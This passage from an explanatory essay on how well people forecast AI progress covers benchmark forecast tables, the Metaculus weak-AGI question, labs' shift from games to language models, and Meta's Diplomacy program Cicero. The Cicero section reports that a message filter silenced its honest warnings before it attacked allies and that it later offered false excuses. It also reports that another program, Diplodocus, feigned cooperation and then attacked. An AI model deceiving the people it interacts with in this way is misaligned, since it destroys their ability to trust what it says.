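| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
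| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Unlikely things do happen, so no single figure here proves that a forecaster was wrong. The four outcomes are also closely related, since improvements in the same language models produced all of them. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were unrelated gives a chance of all four occurring of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which makes the four misses look much worse than they were. The superforecasters still did clearly worse than the experts.

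The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. This is evidence against the idea that they underestimated AI because they underestimated technology in general. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also found. Individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend.

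This may be partly because both groups misjudged how far companies would scale. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra expected a training run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 participants expected much more from AI than most people did. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a comparison of the 2025 forecasts with what happened.

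| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
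| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were much closer than those for 2022. Some participants benefited from knowing that OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time the survey opened, had raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 per cent. Those who overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified expected scores to approach 90 per cent quickly, as scores on popular tests often do. Scores that high may have been nearly impossible. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI found faulty checks in at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems (16 per cent).

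Experts who choose to answer surveys about AI are unlikely to be typical of their profession. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, asks invited experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the top score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

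The experts' predicted date seems to have been five years too late, but the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than the earlier models combined.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI models would be able to complete by the end of the year. The forecasts were of the "time horizon" published by METR, a research organisation that measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. The record at an 80 per cent success rate was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update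 Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The superforecasters now expected models to reach eight hours sooner than the experts did. They predicted 2028, two years before the experts' date and nine years before the public's. Their views on how important AI would be by 2040 had also changed the most since the previous summer, while the public's had changed the least.

### "Weakly general AI"

A Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is unusual in asking about language and a game at once. Metaculus requires a single system to meet four criteria:

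1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for conversation by text and which no program ever won.
2. It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous sentences.
3. It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
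4. It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Winograd sentences resemble Bar-Hillel's example of the playpen. In "The box would not fit in the pen because it was too small", "it" means the pen. If "large" replaces "small", "it" means the box.

Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified" enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress while playing a game. This rules out four specialised programs in one package.

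Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in February 2026 that only the game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports his list, in which he credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the ambiguous sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. A later model than GPT-3 probably deserves the credit for the sentences, because Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3 at just under 90 per cent on the original set and 78 per cent on the harder Winogrande set. Mollick also names three different models, but the question requires a single model to meet every criterion. Still, few people would now expect a system that met the other requirements to fail the language criteria.

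*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it gets no feedback on what to do. DeepMind's Agent57 learned the game, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not hold a conversation.

Metaculus' forecast date moved 16 months later in about 11 months, while language models improved rapidly. In August 2025 the median was 19 April 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from January 2026 to June 2030. By late October the question's page showed a median of 17 October 2027 (Anthony, 2020). On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of questions about general AI showed 23 August 2028.

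Forecasters were probably reacting to a lack of attempts at the game. A laboratory gains little from teaching its best language model to explore an old video game within 100 hours, or to play *Angry Birds*. On the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against success because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, but no system had succeeded by that date.

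### Were most forecasts too slow?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

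He included his own mistakes. As a member of the institute's panel, he forecast a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He thinks one error was to treat a rise from 10 to 12 per cent as comparable to a rise from 2 to 4. If progress on a test is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is comparable to a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings.

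Forecasters have also overestimated some outcomes, including results on SWE-Bench Verified, the performance of programs that recognise altered pictures, and the public's concern about AI. Metaculus users once gave a median date of October 2025 for weakly general AI, which was too early, although a median date gives the event only an even chance of happening by then. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI that found weak and inconclusive evidence that users expected progress too soon.

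The 2021 analysis is the best reason not to apply Todd's finding to earlier years. It covers questions that closed before the surprises of 2022, while his review covers a period of unusually fast progress. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. If progress had slowed, the same method would have produced overestimates. His examples are also not independent, since a better model tends to score higher in both mathematics and programming. Even so, the underestimates on MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath were much larger than most of the overestimates, and they occurred in contests run by different people over five years.

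### The missing forecasts about games

Resolved forecasts about games are scarce. Neither the Hypermind contest nor the AI Digest survey included a game, and the four AI outcomes in the institute's accuracy check were all tests of language or mathematics. Machines had mastered chess and Go before any of these contests began. Scored forecasts can therefore show how much language models surprised people, but not how much game-playing AI did.

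Cotra came closest to a comparison. Using the 2016 AI Impacts survey, she found that AI had progressed more slowly than researchers expected in games and faster than they expected in language. Her result for games depends on counting neglected milestones, such as *Angry Birds*, as misses.

The scored questions also provide little evidence about conversation. Most of the large surprises came in mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exams, where a computer can check the answer, as it can in Go. A forecaster who predicted every MATH score correctly might still not have known whether the same model would recognise a polite refusal.

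## What laboratories chose to work on

Scored forecasts provide little evidence about games, but where laboratories put their staff and computers also shows what they expect. A company that pays dozens of engineers to work on one problem for years usually expects them to make progress. For most of the 2010s, the most prominent laboratories committed more resources to games than to conversation. OpenAI moved most of its resources to language only after a series of small experiments went better than expected.

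### Games as a route to general intelligence

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, first became known for a program that learned to play Atari video games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave the program only the screen image and the score. It reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games, using the same settings for every game.

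For each situation s and joystick action a, the program estimates Q(s, a), the total score it can still expect. After each move, training shifts that estimate towards

r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the number of points just gained, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The factor 0.99 makes later points count for less, so a point a hundred moves away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Nobody has to tell the program which moves were good, but it learns nothing until it scores.

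Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for £400 million, when DeepMind's program had played only seven Atari games. DeepMind turned to Go next, and in November 2016, eight months after the match against Lee Sedol, it announced that it would work on *StarCraft II*.

OpenAI, founded in December 2015, began with similar priorities. In June 2016 four of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, published *OpenAI technical goals*. They wanted to build a household robot, a program that could understand language well enough to be useful, and a single program that could solve a wide variety of games. They noted that promising methods existed for translation and question answering, but not for carrying on a conversation.

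That December OpenAI released Universe, its broadest games project. It gave a program access to more than a thousand games, websites and other applications through the screen, keyboard and mouse that a person would use. OpenAI hoped that a program trained on many of them would quickly master unfamiliar ones, which it said would be a major step towards general intelligence. But the applications ran at normal speed, which made training slow, and a program that clicks at random on a web page almost never completes a task. By 2018 OpenAI had replaced Universe with a library of old console games.

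OpenAI's Dota 2 project went much better. Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. A typical game lasts 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program made about 20,000 moves in that time. A one-on-one version of the program beat a leading professional in August 2017. The team version, OpenAI Five, lost two matches against professionals in 2018, then beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 with a limited choice of characters.

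OpenAI's researchers had themselves believed that such long games would require fundamentally new methods. In 2018 they reported that an existing learning algorithm was enough if run at a large enough scale. The company thus learned from a game that it had underestimated scaling, before it scaled up a language model.

### How OpenAI came to language

OpenAI's language work began as a side project of Alec Radford, a young researcher. Levy (2023) reports in *What OpenAI Really Wants* that Radford first trained a language model on two billion Reddit comments, and that it failed. Because computing power was short, he then tried a narrower set of text, Amazon product reviews.

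In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether the writer was pleased or annoyed. Nobody had labelled the reviews for the network, but tracking the writer's mood made the next character easier to predict. After a small amount of further training on labelled sentences, the system correctly classified 91.8 per cent of a standard set of film review sentences, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best earlier system.

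In a 2023 TED talk, Brockman said this result was when OpenAI knew it had to scale the method up and see where it led. But the company's use of computing power suggests that it changed its mind more slowly. OpenAI published figures for three of its training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

| Program | Date | Computing power for training |
|---|---|---|
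| GPT, the first of the series | Published June 2018 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI Five | Trained June 2018 to April 2019 | About 770 |
| GPT-3 | Published May 2020 | 3,640 |

More than a year after the result that Brockman recalled, OpenAI began a Dota 2 run that used about 800 times as much computing power as the first GPT. The GPT paper had four authors and the Dota 2 paper had 25. If OpenAI was already convinced in 2017, it was not yet spending accordingly. Brockman's memory could still be right, since someone can believe in a method before knowing how to spend a large budget on it.

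Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT on about 7,000 unpublished books, then adjusted it slightly for each of twelve language tests. It beat the best earlier systems on nine of the tests, although many of those systems had been designed for a single test. This gave OpenAI a better reason to work on language models, because one expensive training run could replace many separate projects.

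GPT-2, published in February 2019, could attempt such tasks without the adjustment. In its most famous sample, it continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, inventing a scientist and giving the unicorns four horns. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, recalls GPT-2 as an interesting artefact that sometimes produced whole passages that seemed sensible (ERR Novaator interview, *TI pioneer*). He says nobody at the time expected its statements to be true. His textbook, compiled that year, already explained how to build and train such a network.

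Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and the scaling law published in January 2020 let the company estimate how much a larger model would improve. Training GPT-3 then took almost five times as much computing power as training OpenAI Five. The evidence fits a gradual shift toward language models between 2017 and 2020 better than a sudden one caused by a single discovery.

Other laboratories besides OpenAI were also turning to language. In December 2018, the second AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field, found that researchers were concentrating more on language processing, according to Lab Manager's *Survey of AI Trends Finds Advances in Working with Human Languages*. Two months earlier, Google had published BERT, a language model for analysing text rather than conversing.

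### Other reasons to choose a game

A laboratory may choose games for practical reasons, even if it does not believe that they are easier than conversation. A game provides a score, which makes progress obvious, and a program can play it at many times normal speed. OpenAI Five accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten months, which is more time than any laboratory could have arranged for conversation with people.

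Games also attract publicity. By DeepMind's count, more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo play Lee, and the publicity helped the young company recruit researchers and justify its budget. DeepMind was also working on answering questions about news articles in 2015, but a modest improvement at that task would have drawn no such audience. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, consistently described games as a training ground for methods that would later be useful elsewhere.

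The same doubt applies to the shift to language. The shift became practical when the transformer made it easier to train on many processors at once and the web supplied the text. In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI founder, explained that the company had closed its robotics team because progress was much faster where data was plentiful. The company had not decided that robots mattered less or would never work. Meta later chose to work on the game Diplomacy, which has a definite result and also involves conversation.

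A laboratory's choice of projects is good evidence of where it expected to make measurable progress with the means it had, but much weaker evidence of when it expected machines to converse.

### Amazon's target of twenty minutes

In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams to build a program that could talk coherently and engagingly about popular topics for twenty minutes. The winning team would get $500,000, and its university would get $1 million if the program met the full target. Under the rules of the later contests, a program met that target if it received an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 in the final and two thirds of its conversations stayed coherent and engaging for the whole twenty minutes.

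| Final | Winner | Average duration | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | University of Washington | 10 min 22 s | 3.17 |
| 2018 | University of California, Davis | 9 min 59 s | 3.1 |
| 2020 | Emory University | 7 min 37 s | 3.81 |
| 2021 | Czech Technical University | 14 min 14 s | 3.28 |

None of these winners met the target of twenty minutes and a rating of 4 out of 5. The longest average conversation lasted 71 per cent of the required time, and the highest rating went to the program with the shortest conversations. The judges changed from year to year, so small differences mean little, but the table shows no steady progress towards the target. The University of California, Santa Barbara won a fifth contest in 2023, and the $1 million again went unclaimed.

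The winning programs were mostly collections of specialised parts. The Czech team's Alquist, for example, followed dialogues that people had written in advance and used a neural network to generate a reply when the user said something unexpected. This approach progressed slowly from one final to the next, while language models were advancing quickly by a different one. Someone who judged the prospects for conversation by the Alexa Prize in the summer of 2021 would have had little warning of ChatGPT.

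Amazon must have thought the target was difficult but not hopeless, or it would have had no reason to run a contest. But the prize money was trivial for a company of its size, so offering it does not show much confidence that anybody would succeed soon. In 2025 Amazon rebuilt Alexa around large language models.

### Expectations inside the companies before ChatGPT

The people who built ChatGPT did not foresee how popular it would be, although they were better informed than almost anyone. Hao and Warzel (2023) report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

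Some OpenAI staff doubted that ChatGPT would succeed. Roose (2023) mentions in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released a few months earlier, had flopped. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review in October 2023 that he hadn't known whether ChatGPT was any good. It gave wrong answers to factual questions, and he feared people would find it boring. John Schulman, who led the work, had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public.

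These errors were mostly about demand. OpenAI had been selling developers access to similar models for months, so its staff knew roughly what ChatGPT could do. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told the same magazine that people who spend all their time with the models forget how much they can surprise outsiders. Familiarity may therefore have made the best-informed people worse at predicting the public's reaction.

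At Google, by contrast, some researchers expected great things of conversational AI but could not persuade the company to act. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had helped to build Meena, wanted to release it. *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (Kruppa and Schechner, 2023) reports that executives refused because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. According to The Wall Street Journal, Shazeer had predicted in a memo that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. The two men left in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company.

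Google demonstrated LaMDA, Meena's successor, in May 2021 but did not release it as a product. After ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a small company's, as CNBC reported in December 2022. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, two months later. Google already had a fluent program and worried about what it would say, so the earlier decision not to release it is not evidence that Google thought fluent conversation was far away.

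Bill Gates misjudged the technology, although he had followed OpenAI's work since 2016. In *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023), he recalls challenging the company in mid-2022 to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for university credit. The model had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. He chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as knowledge of facts. He thought the challenge would take two or three years.

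OpenAI showed Gates the result in September. The model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and answered six open-ended ones, and an outside expert gave it a 5, the highest grade. Someone then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child. He thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room could have given.

OpenAI finished training that model, GPT-4, in August 2022, so much of the work must have been under way when Gates set the challenge. That makes it less remarkable that the company took a few months instead of two or three years. GPT-3.5, the generation before, scored a 4 on the same exam in OpenAI's later tests, and 3 is usually enough to pass. Gates underestimated what existing methods could already do at least as much as he underestimated how fast they would improve. Hypermind's forecasters, who lacked his access to the company, made a similar mistake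 about mathematics at about the same time.

### Was the work on games a mistake?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, worked on the part of Universe in which programs used web pages. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field's turn to Atari and other games had been "a misstep", and that OpenAI had made it too. He had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence, because he wanted a program that could do an accountant's work. He thinks his own project was also a mistake because it came far too early. A program that starts with no knowledge and learns from rare rewards uses enormous computing power and learns very little. Developers now build programs that operate a computer on top of a language model, which has already learned what a button or an invoice is.

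Silver and Sutton draw a different lesson from the same period in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that the game-playing programs never moved from simulations with exact scores to the open-ended problems of real life. But they argue that by turning to human text, researchers gave up a program's ability to discover things for itself. Their example of such discovery is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with software checking each step. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

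For tasks without such a check, they propose rewards based on measurable consequences. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and hours of sleep, with the user's feedback determining how much each measurement counts. This could work for fitness advice, but a badly chosen measurement would train the assistant to do the wrong thing.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Karpathy mainly objects to the order in which researchers did things, while Silver and Sutton mainly object to stopping after imitation. Laboratories now train a model on text and then reward it for correct answers, which is consistent with both positions. AlphaGo had earlier learned in the same order, first from human games and then by playing against itself.

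Calling the work on games a "misstep" also underrates what it contributed to ChatGPT. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a reward model like the one OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, but trained on people's choices between two short clips of a program's behaviour. The researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and taught one simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm it had used for Dota 2. Researchers might have developed both methods on text from the beginning, but games and simulations were an inexpensive way to test them.

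### What Stanford's panels wrote in 2016, 2021 and 2026

Stanford University accepted the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) in 2014. Every five years, the study recruits a panel of researchers to assess the field. Its reports show how informed opinion about language changed while the laboratories were making these choices.

The 2016 panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* six months after AlphaGo beat Lee. The report observed that language processing was quickly becoming a commodity for widely spoken languages, and that research was moving towards systems that could hold a dialogue instead of reacting to stock requests. It was right about the direction but gave no date for fluent conversation. It examined eight areas of life, including transport, health care and entertainment, but general conversational programs were not among them.

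The second panel published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 became public. The panel listed language among the fields with major progress, along with vision, speech, planning and robotics. It also expected machines to struggle to develop common-sense reasoning, a judgement that language models have since proved wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, an article in a Vietnamese student newspaper.

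The third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026, focuses on language models. According to a summary of its main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. The panel names software, mathematics and the creative industries as fields that people had thought were beyond AI, and says that few people predicted the current state of AI even five years earlier.

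Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist who chaired the panel, went further, telling the press that nobody had foreseen the success of large language models, SVVN reports. His earlier writing suggests that he, at least, did not. In *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), he ranked tasks by difficulty, listing chess as solved and understanding a story and answering questions about it as "nowhere near solved". But "nobody" is too strong, because Shazeer had expected conversational programs to transform Google's business, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 had given several language tasks an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

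Wooldridge also gave a talk at Stanford that month. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announced the talk, said it would discuss why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The panel now expects scaling to contribute less. Constantin (2026) explains in *Stanford AI100 report* that new high-quality data is running short and computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel therefore expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to matter more. It still thinks the next five years will bring as many surprises as the last five if the current pace continues.

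## Diplomacy, a game that requires conversation

A program that plays the board game Diplomacy has to negotiate as well as choose moves, so its results give some evidence about which ability was harder to build.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. If nobody reaches 18, the players can agree to a draw, or the game ends after a fixed number of turns and each player's score depends on how many centres they hold.

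Before each round of moves, players negotiate in private, two at a time. Everyone then writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so one unit cannot dislodge another by itself. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which stays where it is and adds its strength to the attack. The supporting unit can belong to another player, which gives players a reason to make deals, but nothing enforces those deals.

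This is full-press Diplomacy. In the no-press version, players send no messages and have to guess one another's intentions from the moves.

### Why self-play is not enough

In an example from *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), Austria asks Italy to support an army moving from Vienna to Bohemia, and Italy asks for Austrian support into Bulgaria in return. If a German army is holding Bohemia, Austria can take it only with Italy's help. But Italy could accept the deal and then, instead of supporting the move, send its army into Trieste, a neighbouring Austrian supply centre. Austria would find out only when the players revealed their orders.

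Suppose two copies of a program have played Austria and Italy millions of times. They might develop a convention in which Italy enters Trieste in spring to offer an alliance, then leaves in autumn before the centre changes hands. This works between copies because each can predict the other's moves. A human playing Austria would see an invasion and probably attack Italy instead of Germany. More self-play would not correct this, because no player in the training games treats the move as an invasion.

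In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or Go, certain self-play methods converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating, however much computing power the program has. The program then has to predict what people are likely to do, and its own moves and messages have to make sense to them.

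### What people expected of the full game

When Meta presented its program Cicero in November 2022, it described Diplomacy as a challenge that people had viewed for decades as nearly impossible (Meta, 2022). Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way* that the game was "long considered beyond the reach of AI". Both descriptions came after Cicero's success, and neither names anyone who had made such a forecast. The 2016 AI Impacts survey did not ask about Diplomacy.

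Noam Brown, one of Cicero's makers, made the clearest individual forecast. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), he recalls that when he started the project in 2019, he expected it to take a decade. It took about three years. A machine that could discuss strategy with people and build trust had seemed like "science fiction" to him.

Brown said this after the project had succeeded, so his memory may exaggerate his earlier doubts. But he knew from experience how quickly game-playing programs could improve. His poker program Libratus had beaten leading professionals in 2017 by a margin he says players had not believed possible. His doubts about Diplomacy were about the conversation, and he formed them in the year OpenAI published GPT-2.

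Expert players' expectations are harder to date, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) summarises their general view that the best players master communication as well as tactics. If this is right, a program that negotiates badly should struggle against good players even if it moves its armies well.

### Programs for the silent game

Researchers made progress on the no-press game first. They had studied Diplomacy programs since the 1980s but relied on hand-written rules until recently, according to DeepMind's *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules with DipNet, a neural network trained to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games. DipNet beat the best rule-based programs. Training a copy by self-play did not make it measurably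 stronger. DeepMind had more success in 2020 by repeatedly training a program to play well against its own earlier versions.

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) added a search for good moves on each turn and in 2021 reported human-level play in games without messages. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a program they trained by self-play alone, without human games. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, programs trained this way were superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, because they had learned habits that potential allies did not share.

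To solve this problem, the team penalised a program during self-play for straying too far from human behaviour. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, which the team trained this way. Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games.

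Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, a program that sent no messages, played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players often regard as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer to cooperate. When Zijlstra trusted it enough to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

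### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

For Cicero, Meta's team combined a planning program of this kind with a language model. They had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, with almost 13 million messages in total. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, about one sixty-fifth as many as GPT-3. It wrote the messages, while the planning program set Cicero's goals and revised the plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

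Cicero first predicts what all the players will do. It starts from a model that imitates human players, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is easy to exploit. If an opponent writes "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!", a pure imitator might leave Paris, because such messages usually follow a real agreement in the records. Cicero therefore also considers how good each move is for the player making it. If the imitation model gives action a the probability τ(a), and Q(a) is the action's expected value, the adjusted probability is proportional to

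τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The number λ determines how closely the prediction follows the imitation model. If the model gives a 20 per cent chance of staying in Paris, and staying is worth 0.3 more than leaving, then λ = 0.1 raises the chance of staying to 83 per cent, while λ = 10 leaves it close to 20 per cent. Cicero repeats the calculation many times, because each player's best move depends on what the others are likely to do. If keeping a promise would badly hurt a player's position, the calculation lowers the predicted chance that the player will keep it. Cicero does not check separately for lies during a game.

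Cicero then chooses a move for itself and a move for the player it is talking to. Its own move is the one with the highest expected value against the predicted moves, adjusted only slightly towards human behaviour. The other player's move is the plausible one that helps Cicero most. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of moves an intent.

In one test position, conversation affected Cicero's plan, but the other player could not simply dictate it. Cicero was playing France and offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85 per cent and withdrew its own fleet. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent and kept its armies on the coast. When England agreed only if France also left Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left its armies in place.

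Next, the language model writes several messages that fit the intent. To train it, the team used software to label each message in the records with the moves the two players would probably have made if the conversation had ended there. Experts rated messages for 126 game situations and found that 62 per cent were consistent with the board when the model had only the conversation to go on, compared with 87 per cent when it also had the board and the intent.

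Perplexity, which had closely tracked conversational quality in tests of Google's Meena, fell only from 8.0 to 7.7. The messages made sense much more often, even though predictions of human messages improved only slightly.

Finally, Cicero filters out bad messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and they caught 83 per cent of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A third estimates how each message would affect the other players' moves and removes any that would hurt Cicero, such as an honest announcement of an attack.

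This last filter had the side effect of silencing Cicero when it was about to attack an ally. Cicero's messages had to match its plans, and the filter rejected every honest one. Zijlstra noticed that Cicero often began the next round by apologising for not seeing the ally's message in time, presumably because human players use the same excuse. Allies often believed it the first time. An opponent who knew how Cicero worked could have treated its silence as a warning. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* also suggests that opponents could exploit Cicero if they knew how honest it was.

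### The league games of 2022

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The league limited each round of negotiation to five minutes so that games could finish within two hours. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so the average is 14.3 per cent. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent and its opponents 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more. It also won an eight-game league tournament with 21 participants.

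Cicero was thus a strong player, although a commentary in Communications of the ACM noted that it was not near world-champion level. Only one player said they suspected it might be a program. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped hide its mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones. The players also had little reason to be suspicious. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that the team knew Cicero could not pass a Turing test if people questioned it, so they did not tell players about it until afterwards.

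Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the University of Southern California, questioned how much conversation had contributed to Cicero's results. He told USC ICT that experts had judged about 10 per cent of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the board. The experts rated those messages before filtering, so players probably saw fewer errors. The league results could not show how much the messages contributed, because Cicero always used them together with its planning.

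### Good strategy, weak persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the other seats, and told the people they would be playing against a program. Cicero won 20 games, but it had 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. The supply centres are clearer evidence of its strength. When Cicero played Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people playing Austria.

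To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people for their planned orders before each negotiation and recorded Cicero's plans at the same point. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent. In a check, the software that detected persuasion missed more than a quarter of the cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

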